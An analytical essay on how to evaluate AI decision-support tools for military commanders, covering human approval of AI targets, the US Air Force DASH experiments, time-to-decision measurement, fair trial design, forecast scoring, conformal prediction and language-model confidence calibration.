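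Evidence from actual operations is in dispute. Responsible Statecraft relays a claim by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet 972 Magazine that approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza was reduced to a few seconds of rubber-stamping. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of this kind about the Lavender system are probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. If they are right, human judgement still governed the outcome, but mainly through whoever set the confidence threshold, and the officer who approved each case had little left to decide. Accountability would then be stronger than critics fear, because someone chose the threshold, but the individual approvals would be no more meaningful.

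The critics are right about the danger. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), who favour careful adoption, accept in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's control of a system. But a headquarters chooses the volume and the deadlines. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a better division of labour in which, in a perfect world, software would take over technical detail and people would spend more of their time on larger choices, such as complying with the law.

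A headquarters can calculate when its officers will have to approve recommendations without properly checking them. Three officers working from 18:00 to 22:00 have a total of 720 minutes. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can check 24 recommendations in an evening if they do nothing else. If the tool sends them 100, at least 76 will not get a proper check. The commander can add staff, shorten the check, move the deadline, or limit the tool to 24 recommendations. If none of these is possible, the commander should state openly that the software is deciding the rest, and hold it to the same standard of proof as a system that acts alone.

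## How to measure time to decision

Time to decision runs from a defined triggering event to the commander's committed choice, and includes the time spent checking any advice. This is the time that matters to a commander, but published figures often cover only how long the software takes to produce its output. A headquarters also has to know how long each part of a decision takes so that it can work out how many recommendations its officers can check in an evening.

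People can disagree about when that interval starts and when it ends. Suppose the civilian engineers leave the middle crossing at 19:40. A message about it reaches the convoy's headquarters at 20:00, an officer opens it at 20:09, and the staff reruns its tool at 20:14. The new recommendation appears eight seconds later. The commander chooses the north crossing at 21:00, and the transport company acknowledges the order at 21:10. People could truthfully report the time to decision as eight seconds, 46 minutes, an hour or an hour and a half.

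The best time to start the clock is 20:00, when the message arrives, even though nobody has read it yet. Starting at 20:09 would leave out the nine minutes the message spent in an inbox, a delay that sorting software might remove. Starting at 19:40 would include a delay that happened outside the headquarters.

The clock should stop when the commander has told somebody to act on the choice. Suppose the commander chooses a crossing at 21:00. If the commander switches to the south crossing at 21:15 without new information, the 21:00 choice was not a commitment, and the clock runs until 21:15. If a new message at 21:05 changes the problem, a second decision begins with its own clock. Without these rules, a staff could lower its average decision time by announcing choices early and correcting them afterwards.

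Work done before the trigger should be recorded separately. If a contractor spends two days cleaning the road data so that the tool can read it, those days don't count toward the time to decision, but a headquarters without a contractor will have to find time for that work.

### Where the hour goes

The hour between 20:00 and 21:00 might divide up like this.

| Part | What happens in the convoy case | Minutes |
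|---|---|---|
| Waiting for data | The message sits unread, then the staff asks for a new gauge reading | 14 |
| Generating options | Officers write three courses of action | 16 |
| Checking | They compare routes, fuel and bridge loads with the records | 12 |
| Deliberating | The commander weighs the minefield against the chance of a closed crossing | 10 |
| Approving | The commander chooses and passes on the order | 8 |

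If a tool made the option writing instantaneous, the headquarters would save 16 of 60 minutes, or 27%. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

new time / old time = 1 − f + f/s.

If writing takes 16 minutes of a 60-minute decision (f = 16/60), software that cuts it to eight seconds makes the writing 120 times faster but shortens the whole decision by only 26%, to about 44 minutes. Making the software another ten times faster would save about seven more seconds.

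Even the 27% figure is correct only if the steps follow one another. If the officers write their options during the 14-minute wait for data, the two steps together take 16 minutes, and removing the writing saves only two. An observer therefore needs a rule for minutes in which several things happen at once, and a sensible one is to assign each minute to whatever was holding up the decision. Software can log when messages arrive and when options appear, but usually only a person in the room can tell deliberating from waiting.

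### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has timed AI decision-support tools in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams, mostly from companies, build tools there for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. According to DefenseScoop, the Air Force divides command and control into 52 functions, 13 of them in battle management. Each round in 2025 covered one function.

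| Round | What the tools did | People without tools | Tools, or people using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Suggested possible actions | No time published | Average decision time fell seven-fold |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Three options in about 16 minutes | Ten options in about eight seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generated courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, best tool 97% viable |
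| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in that time |
| DASH, July 2026 | Suggested actions and generated courses of action | No figures published | No figures published |

In DASH-1, four companies and a military team wrote software that recommended what a force could do about an object it had found, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reported that the software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate. Crews worked first without the tools and then with them on similar problems, so the seven-fold figure combines the effect of the software with the effect of practice.

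Most of the official accounts are by Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of an Air Force wing. The accounts describe the experiments' set-up in useful detail, but they are announcements and lack the sample sizes and definitions that a trial report would give.

Sources disagree about how much faster the software was in DASH-2. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staffs took 16 minutes to deliver a full set of options and the software took eight seconds, which makes the software 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per option instead, 320 seconds for staffs and 0.8 for the software, and calculated that the software was 400 times faster. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the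 team behind the experiments, put the gain at sixteen-fold. That would cut 16 minutes to one minute rather than eight seconds, so he and Claude must have been timing different things. One airman in the same article remembered the work taking about ten minutes without the tools.

Accounts of quality in DASH-2 also differ. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said that some of the software's options would not have worked, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was cloudy. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reported that the software's accuracy was on a par with people's. Both accounts can be right if the people also made many mistakes. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single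 correction would have raised this above 90%, but nobody had yet tested the corrected program.

In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British personnel planned responses to more complicated problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting naval vessel. The table's figures come from Ohlund and Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which the Air Force published in January 2026. Ohlund also described the software as up to 90% faster. Taking 90% off 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, which doesn't quite match "under a minute" either.

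The May 2026 round, called MASH (the M stands for "multi"), linked tools from different companies so that the output of one became the input of the next. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain recalled that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier. With the tool, they completed five or six, which works out at roughly ten minutes each. But the team had also had another week to learn, so the tool may not explain all of the difference. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still going on and offered only early trends on speed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Accuracy is the more pressing question for linked tools, because errors accumulate. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chain would be right 73% of the time.

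In July 2026 a Space Force officer led the crew, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured every run, with and without the companies' tools. Operators and developers could see the results immediately, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no times or accuracy figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are much closer to a commander's work but harder to score.

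### What operators said about trust

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that she had arrived sceptical and came to trust the software as she used it. She described some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that still needed work. Battle managers in DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made them more confident in their decisions. One of them, Captain Steven Mohan, said that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

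These accounts are believable, but they come from a few people whom officials or journalists chose to quote. The participants had also spent days beside developers who fixed their complaints almost immediately, so a headquarters that receives finished software from a distant supplier may have a different experience. Henley gives no before-and-after trust ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether trust grew most among the crews whose tools were most often right.

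If officers have to finish the "80% solution" Nguyen mentioned before a commander can use it, the time to decision should include the minutes they spend finishing it.

### The 97% and the 48%

DASH-3's headline result compares the best tool with typical human performance. Seven teams built tools, and picking the top scorer after seeing the results exaggerates how good it is. If all seven tools were equally good, each producing viable plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each, there would be a 74% chance that at least one tool scored 95% or more by luck. It would be fairer to report the scores of all seven tools and all the human crews, or to test the winner again on new problems.

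The accounts also leave out how many plans each percentage is based on. If the 97% means that 32 of 33 plans were viable, the tool's true rate could be as low as about 86%, at the 95% confidence used for the flood nights. If it means 97 of 100, the true rate could be as low as about 92%.

This kind of luck cannot explain most of a 49-point gap, but the experiment's conditions might explain much of it. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken people beyond their normal training, given them an hour, and kept them under pressure. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for space, cyberspace and the sea. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot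 parts of them under pressure.

The software has a real advantage in that it retains information people forget. The result is relevant to a staff rushing to solve an unfamiliar problem, but it doesn't show that experienced planners fail half the time at work they do every week.

The company behind the 97% tool had also converted all the briefing data beforehand into a form its software could use, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. The "under a minute" figure excludes this work. The convoy's headquarters would have to do similar work whenever a road authority changed its forms.

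The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges, states their criteria, or reports whether they knew which plans came from software. A judge who knows a plan came from software might grade it more strictly, or more generously if it looks complete.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people supplied its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Such an announcement is much easier to use than a forecast of cloud over a target. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the event, described weather as something for the crew to work through. Claude's example of a bad option in DASH-2 was one that failed to allow for cloud, so the 97% does not show that developers have fixed that fault. Ohlund reported that his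 team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day is an ordinary planning mistake and might not count as a hallucination.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that no tool in the experiment was ready for operations, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out. DASH-3 makes it plausible that good software, with well-prepared data, can draft workable plans for unfamiliar problems far faster than a stressed crew. Finding out how much sooner a commander could decide requires a separate measurement.

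### The cost of checking

DASH-2 allows a rough estimate of the time needed to check options. If an officer needs two minutes to check each option, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes in which staffs wrote three.

The staff's own options need checking too, at least if their authors didn't do it while writing. Three options at two minutes each bring the staff's total to 22 minutes, compared with 20 minutes and eight seconds for the tool. An advantage of 120 to one has shrunk to about 9%, though the commander does get seven more options. If each check takes c minutes, the two totals are equal when

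16 + 3c = 0.13 + 10c,

which gives c ≈ 2.3. Whenever a check takes longer than about two minutes and 16 seconds, ten generated options take more time than three written ones. The mistakes that Claude described were subtle, and subtle mistakes take longer to find.

If the commander wants three workable options, an officer can check the ten in order and stop at the third that works. This takes 3/v checks on average when a share v of the options is workable.

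| Share of options that are workable | Average checks to find three | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.1 | 6 minutes |
| 70% | 4.3 | 9 minutes |
| 48% | 6.3 | 13 minutes |

These averages assume a long list and checks that catch every fault. Under these assumptions, raising the workable share from 70% to 97% saves more than two minutes, compared with eight seconds from making the software instantaneous.

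Officers cannot check every option when a tool generates hundreds. Two of the companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At two minutes per option, an officer would need ten hours to check the options for one problem. Officers therefore see only the top of a ranked list, and the ranking largely determines the choice. Ohlund distinguishes between a person "in the loop", who helps to build the decision, and a person "on the loop", who makes the final choice after the computer has made, sorted and prioritised the recommendations. With 300 options per problem, only the second role is realistic. The quality of the ranking then matters much more than the number of options, and a test should score the options that officers see.

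### Claims from operations

Figures from real headquarters sound more convincing than those from an experiment, but they usually measure something other than decision time.

*Beyond Targeting*, the CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), attributes the claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000 to a 2024 analysis by CSET and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. That analysis compares the corps that used Maven in 2022 with the targeting staff of the Iraq war in 2003. The claim is about staffing. If both groups handled the same number of targets per hour, the labour per target fell by 99%, but each target could still have taken just as long from start to finish. Communications and weapons also changed in the 19 years between the two cases, as well as the software.

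Admiral Cooper wrote on X on 11 March 2026 that AI turns hours or days into seconds, without identifying the processes or saying when they begin and end. If he meant a search through surveillance records, his claim could be literally true even if the commander deliberates for as long as before.

The claim that Maven can make 1,000 recommendations an hour is harder to trace to a first source. Anyone who repeats it should find out whether the 1,000 was a goal, the peak of a demonstration or an average in service. In each case it describes output. A result from the study of queues, Little's law, relates output to time:

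average number of items in progress = items finished per hour × average hours per item.

If 20 people each handle one recommendation at a time and together finish 1,000 an hour, each recommendation gets 20/1,000 of an hour, or 72 seconds. If 2,000 people working the same way finish the same number an hour, each recommendation gets two hours. Output alone therefore cannot show how much attention each recommendation got.

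The same problem affects target counts from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, with suitable caution, that news stories and Central Command's public statements suggest AI tools made the campaign's rapid targeting possible. A count of targets struck measures output, which depends on how many aircraft and weapons were available and how many targets analysts had prepared before the campaign began. If analysts spent years compiling the list, forces could strike many targets on the first day without anyone making a fast decision. The count would be evidence about decision time only if Central Command also published, for a sample of targets, when the information arrived, when a person started reviewing it, and when someone approved the strike.

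### Designing a fair trial

Finney told SIGNAL Media that a new capability has to be measured against something before anyone can know that it helps. DASH rightly included a baseline, and a few changes would make the comparison much stronger.

Evaluators should randomize who uses the tool and when. For example, they could sort 40 past flood nights into 20 pairs of similar difficulty. For each staff and pair, they would toss a coin to decide which night the staff works on with the tool and which without, then toss again to decide which night comes first. This spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly. Without randomization, improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the tool. If a decision takes 60 minutes in the first week, would take 48 in the second through practice alone, and takes 40 with the tool, a before-and-after comparison would show a saving of 33%, but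 the tool itself saves only eight minutes out of 48, or 17%.

Both conditions need the same documents, training time and deadline. The developers must not change the software until the trial ends. In DASH, developers improved the software between runs, which is a good way to build a tool but means the results don't apply to any single version. Real-time scores, such as those in the July 2026 round, should stay hidden from the staffs, because people who can see a clock may hurry.

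Average decision times can be misleading because a tool may speed up easy decisions and slow down hard ones. Here are ten invented decision times under each condition.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 58, 90 |
| Mean | 20 | 20 |
| Median | 20 | 7 |
| Slowest | 24 | 90 |

The tool cuts the median time, the middle value, by 65% but doesn't change the mean. A commander with an hour to decide would want to know about the last two cases, which were slow perhaps because the staff struggled to understand a strange recommendation. The trial should report the median along with a measure of the slow cases, such as the time within which staffs made nine out of ten decisions.

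If each session ends after 60 minutes, the 90-minute decision will not be observed, because the staff will still be undecided when the session ends. Leaving that case out reduces the mean with the tool from 20 minutes to about 12, which makes the tool look better by omitting a case where it failed to help. The analyst should record the case as "more than 60 minutes" and count it. The median is still seven minutes, and the share of decisions made within the hour is nine out of ten with the tool and ten out of ten without it.

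Any staff can decide faster by making worse decisions, so decision times can be compared fairly only when the decisions are equally good. One solution is to give staffs several deadlines and score their decisions at each.

| Deadline | Right crossing without the tool | Right crossing with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 60% |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 70% |
| 60 minutes | 70% | 73% |

In this example, staffs with the tool reach 70% accuracy in half the time. Comparing 15 minutes with the tool to 60 minutes without it would suggest a four-fold gain, but the faster staffs were right ten percentage points less often. When the answer is a whole plan, and can't be checked against a fact such as which crossing is open, at least two judges should score every plan, using criteria set in advance and a common format that hides who or what wrote it.

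Quality determines how large the trial has to be. A seven-fold change in speed would be obvious after a handful of decisions. A fall in quality is much harder to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p to q at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

independent decisions. For a fall from 80% to 70%, that is 290. A two-week experiment with some 20 problems an hour might reach that number of decisions, but not with 290 independent crews and situations. A claim that errors stayed "on par" can therefore be sincere and still miss a loss of ten percentage points.

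### Thought or tempo

If a fair trial shows that the convoy's tool saves 15 minutes, the headquarters can use that time to check and deliberate more, decide earlier, or make more decisions. Participants in DASH described more than one of these uses. Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force told Henley that AI would free up time for the human aspects of warfare. In the Department of War's account, Ohlund valued the greater output because commanders could carry out several attacks at once. In MASH, the captain's team used the time to get through five or six taskings instead of one.

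Logging the time spent on each of the five parts of a decision shows how a headquarters uses the time a tool saves. If option writing falls from 16 minutes to one while checking and deliberating rise from 22 to 37, the headquarters has spent the whole saving on thought, and the decision still takes an hour. If checking and deliberating stay at 22 minutes and the next decision starts 15 minutes sooner, the saving has increased tempo. If they fall below 22, the tool has led people to hurry through steps it didn't perform. Longer deliberation doesn't guarantee better thinking, so a trial should also compare a fixed deadline with a condition in which staffs may commit as soon as they are ready. If choices improve only under the fixed deadline, staffs that are free to commit early are giving up time that would have helped them.

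Some processes run on a fixed schedule. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the 72-hour schedule for air sorties is decades old, and they see AI as an opportunity to reconsider it. Until the schedule changes, faster staff work gives planners more time for each plan. Shortening the schedule would remove that extra time, perhaps for good reason, since a target may move within three days.

Deciding faster is useful when delay would remove an option. If a request from the headquarters can influence where the engineers go only until they load their equipment at 20:30, a decision at 20:15 is much better than one at 21:00. An earlier decision also gives subordinates more time to prepare, which is the purpose of NATO's one-third guideline.

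At other times, waiting brings information. Suppose the middle crossing has a 50% chance of being open, and there is a 20% chance that the engineers will report their final choice between 20:00 and 22:00. A commander who chooses at 20:00 is right half the time. One who waits until 22:00 is right in 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% of cases, assuming that silence from the engineers doesn't change the odds. Choosing at 20:00 gives the drivers two more hours to prepare but lowers the chance of being right by ten percentage points, and measuring only decision time misses that loss of accuracy.

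## How to measure the uncertainty that remains

Residual uncertainty is what a commander still does not know about the relevant factors when making a decision. For example, waiting until 22:00 may bring a report from the engineers, but on most nights the commander has to choose a crossing without knowing which one will open. A tool can appear to reduce this uncertainty just by giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1. To check whether it has, a headquarters has to compare those probabilities with what happened over many nights.

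### Chance, missing knowledge and unlisted possibilities

Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction. Whether a well-maintained truck will burst a tyre tomorrow is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of study tonight will reveal the answer. If a commander doesn't know whether the engineers chose the north crossing at 20:00, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a radio call could resolve it.

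A question can change from one kind to the other. At 19:00 nobody can look up the answer because the engineers have not decided, but by 21:00 they may have. The commander mainly needs to know whether the staff could settle the question before the deadline. If so, they can send a drone or keep calling. If not, they should prepare for being wrong, for instance by loading enough fuel to drive back from a closed crossing.

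The tool's probabilities also leave out any possibility that nobody listed. If the civil authorities reserve the open crossing for ambulances until noon, for example, none of the tool's output covers this, because it divides 100% among three crossings. In Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, Ryan Close of the US Army's night vision laboratory similarly warned of "unknown unknowns" that are almost impossible to test AI against. A headquarters can at least add "something else" to every list and give it a probability above zero.

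### Four measures and what each one misses

On one flood night, before seeing any advice, the commander gives the middle crossing a probability of 0.5, the north 0.3 and the south 0.2. The tool gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. It is zero when one outcome is certain and 1.58 bits when three outcomes are equally likely. The commander's probabilities have an entropy of 1.49 bits and the tool's have an entropy of 0.88, an apparent reduction of 0.60 bits.

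The formula doesn't use outcomes, so entropy cannot show whether the probabilities are accurate. Software that picked a crossing at random every night and gave it a 99% probability would have an entropy of only 0.09 bits. Entropy also depends on which possibilities people list. If the commander sets aside 5% for "something else" and shrinks the other three figures in proportion, entropy rises from 1.49 to 1.70 bits, although the commander knows as much as before.

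The logarithmic score uses the outcome. It is the loss

L = −log₂ p(what happened),

so lower is better. If the middle crossing opens, the commander loses 1 bit and the tool 0.32. If the south crossing opens, the commander loses 2.32 bits and the tool 4.32. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens has an infinite loss, which ruins the average for good. Headquarters that use this score therefore need a minimum, such as 1%, for every listed outcome.

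The Brier score adds up squared errors instead:

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where oᵢ is 1 for the crossing that opened and 0 for the others. For the three crossings it runs from 0 to 2. Many studies score only one event or one answer, which gives a scale from 0 to 1 on which a constant 50% scores 0.25, so figures from different studies are often not comparable. The Brier score is more forgiving of rare disasters than the logarithmic score. When a crossing opens against the odds, it barely distinguishes a forecaster who gave it 1% from one who gave it 0.01%, though the second made a claim a hundred times stronger.

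Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state their true beliefs. Neither accounts for how much an error harms the mission.

Calibration error isolates one part of forecasting quality. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins, such as all those between 70% and 80%, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with how often the event happened:

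ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. ECE stands for expected calibration error. A tool that gives the middle crossing 60% every night, on a river where it opens on 60% of nights, has an ECE of zero but cannot tell one night from another.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose that on 50 nights a tool forecasts a 60% chance that the middle crossing will open, and it opens on 80% of them. On another 50 nights the tool forecasts 90%, and the crossing opens on 70%. If one bin holds all 100 forecasts, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. If the 60% and 90% forecasts go in separate bins, the ECE is 0.20.

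A formula from 1973, the Murphy decomposition, shows how the Brier score for a single event combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Here "reliability" means the penalty for poor calibration. Resolution is the credit for distinguishing nights when the event is likely from nights when it is not. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. The tool that always gives 60% has no penalty and no credit, so its score is just the uncertainty term, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A tool has to score lower than that to be worth buying.

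### More confident and worse informed

Suppose the records show that on nights like this one the middle crossing opens 60% of the time, the north 25% and the south 15%. The expected loss is then the average over those frequencies. For the tool's probabilities it is

0.6 × 0.32 + 0.25 × 2.74 + 0.15 × 4.32 = 1.53 bits.

| | Commander before advice | Tool | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, north, south | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 |
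| Entropy | 1.49 bits | 0.88 bits | 1.35 bits |
| Expected logarithmic loss | 1.38 bits | 1.53 bits | 1.35 bits |
| Expected Brier score | 0.570 | 0.615 | 0.555 |
| Error for the middle crossing | 10 points too low | 20 points too high | None |
| Most likely crossing | Middle | Middle | Middle |

A commander who adopts the tool's probabilities becomes more confident but worse informed. Entropy falls by 0.60 bits, while expected loss rises by 0.14 bits. If the tool's probabilities were right, its expected loss would equal its entropy, 0.88 bits, but the expected loss is 0.64 bits higher. A headquarters can look for a gap like this in its own records as a sign of overconfidence.

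A few nights of experience would probably not reveal the problem, because the middle crossing opens on 60% of these nights, and each time the tool scores better than the commander. It scores worse on the other 40%. A headquarters would need about 420 independent nights to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the tool's logarithmic loss is worse than the commander's. It would need only about 40 for the same chance of showing that the middle crossing opens less often than the 80% the tool predicts, so staffs should check calibration first.

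An overconfident tool can still be useful. If outcomes it gives an 80% chance consistently happen 60% of the time, the staff can replace 80% with 60%. Once they also correct the other two figures, the tool's expected loss falls from 1.53 bits to 1.35. The staff need data from enough past nights to estimate the correction, and they have to estimate it again for each new model.

If the three roads are equally safe, tonight's decision is the same under all three sets of probabilities, because each favours the middle crossing. That crossing opens on 60% of nights whichever set the commander believes, so the tool has changed the commander's confidence but not the convoy's chance of crossing.

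Better scores don't always produce better choices, either. Suppose the north road is safer, and the commander would accept a chance of success up to 25 percentage points lower to use it. The middle crossing leads by only 20 points in the commander's own estimates, which favors going north, but by 65 points in the tool's, which favors the middle. The true lead is 35 points, so the tool's estimates lead to the right choice despite their worse score.

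### When more reconnaissance is worth the trouble

The value of information is the improvement that a commander can expect from finding something out before choosing:

value = average result of the best choice after each possible finding − result of the best choice now.

Information has no value for a decision if every possible finding would lead to the same choice. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this kind of statistical decision theory in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* to judge what a forecast adds.

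Suppose the staff can send a drone over the middle road at 21:00. If the middle crossing is going to open, the drone finds engineering vehicles there 90% of the time. If another crossing is going to open, the drone still finds some 20% of the time, because other crews use the road. The commander should choose the middle crossing if the drone finds vehicles, but the north crossing becomes the best choice if it finds none.

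| Probabilities used | Success without the flight | Vehicles found, middle chosen and open | None found, north chosen and open | Success with the flight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's | 50% | 45% | 24% | 69% | 19 points |
| Tool's | 80% | 72% | 12% | 84% | 4 points |
| True | 60% | 54% | 20% | 74% | 14 points |

Suppose the drone also guards the camp, so the commander will send it only if the flight raises the chance of success by at least ten percentage points. The flight meets that threshold on the commander's own figures but not on the tool's overconfident ones. A commander who trusts the tool will therefore keep the drone at camp and lower the chance of success by 14 percentage points, even though the tool correctly identified the most likely crossing.

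The drone example also shows why a fall in entropy is a poor measure of useful information. If the drone finds no vehicles, the commander's original probabilities become 11% for the middle, 53% for the north and 36% for the south. Entropy falls by only 0.12 bits, to 1.37, but the convoy changes route. A commander who had started from the tool's probabilities would be better informed after the flight but feel less certain, because entropy would rise from 0.88 to 1.46 bits.

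The calculation is only as good as the probabilities and the list it uses. If nobody thought to list the ambulance rule, the formula gives no value to a phone call that would reveal it.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a tool's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, without assuming that the probabilities are accurate. For the convoy, the set might be "middle or north".

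1. The staff collects 40 past nights that the tool did not train on and for which it knows which crossing opened.
2. For each night it calculates a score, 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the crossing that opened. A high score means that the tool was surprised.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of nights and α the accepted miss rate. Here that is 41 × 0.9 = 36.9, so it takes the 37th smallest. Suppose this score is 0.87.
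4. Tonight it lists every crossing whose score would be 0.87 or less, which means every crossing with a probability of at least 0.13.

If the tool gives 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the set is "middle or north". If it gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the set contains all three crossings, and the commander learns that the tool cannot narrow the choice.

The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that tonight could have come anywhere in the sequence of nights without changing the odds. Tonight's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 41, so the chance that it falls within the first 37 is at least 37/41, or 90.2%. The guarantee holds even if the tool's probabilities are bad, because a bad tool produces larger sets.

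The 90% is an average over nights and over possible choices of past cases, so it does not apply to tonight's set in particular. If the sets contain the right crossing on all 30 easy nights but only six of ten hard ones, the average is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues point out that published work sometimes wrongly describes these sets as individual measures of uncertainty. A guarantee for every individual case would require further assumptions about the data. The staff could calibrate hard nights separately, but with only ten of them, the threshold would be the worst of the ten scores.

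Context shift, when conditions in use differ from those in testing, breaks the guarantee because the new nights are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The old nights were 30 easy and ten hard. If half of next month's nights are hard, the sets will contain the right crossing only 80% of the time, even if the tool performs as before on each type. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this problem and reviews ways of reweighting past cases to match the new mix.

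A shift in the data can do much greater damage. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated prediction sets for eight supply-chain tasks on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, aiming for 90% of the sets to contain the right answer. When tested on data from after July 2020, that share, called coverage, fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight tasks but did not indicate which ones would fail.

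The model's failures were worse on tasks where it depended heavily on one input, although it did much better on two of these tasks than on the worst ones. The pattern was much weaker for other types of model. It would still make sense to check whether the tool's forecast for the convoy depends mostly on one gauge.

Some shifts don't show in the inputs. Gauges and reports may look the same even though a new engineering team is making different choices. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found this kind of shift the most dangerous for a model in use, because only known outcomes can reveal it. One correction for visible shifts gave no answer in up to 76% of cases. Other methods widen the prediction sets after misses and narrow them after successes, but they also have to wait for outcomes, so a convoy that disappears for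 a week delays the correction.

### How well language models state their confidence

In 2019 Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the US Army's work on future armoured vehicles, suggested that all information from a machine should come with a "confidence factor", according to Breaking Defense. A language model will give one whenever asked, but whether it indicates how likely the answer is to be correct depends on the model and the question.

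*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models predicted a person's age at death and estimated the probability that their prediction was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, their average estimate was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

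Models that reason before answering did much better on that test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. Later models are not uniformly better, though. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a recent model, had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 scored worse than someone would by guessing and stating 25% confidence in each answer.

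A single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models have the same Brier score to three decimal places, and that score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The spread between models is much stronger evidence that calibration varies, so a headquarters cannot assume that a replacement model's 80% will mean the same as its predecessor's.

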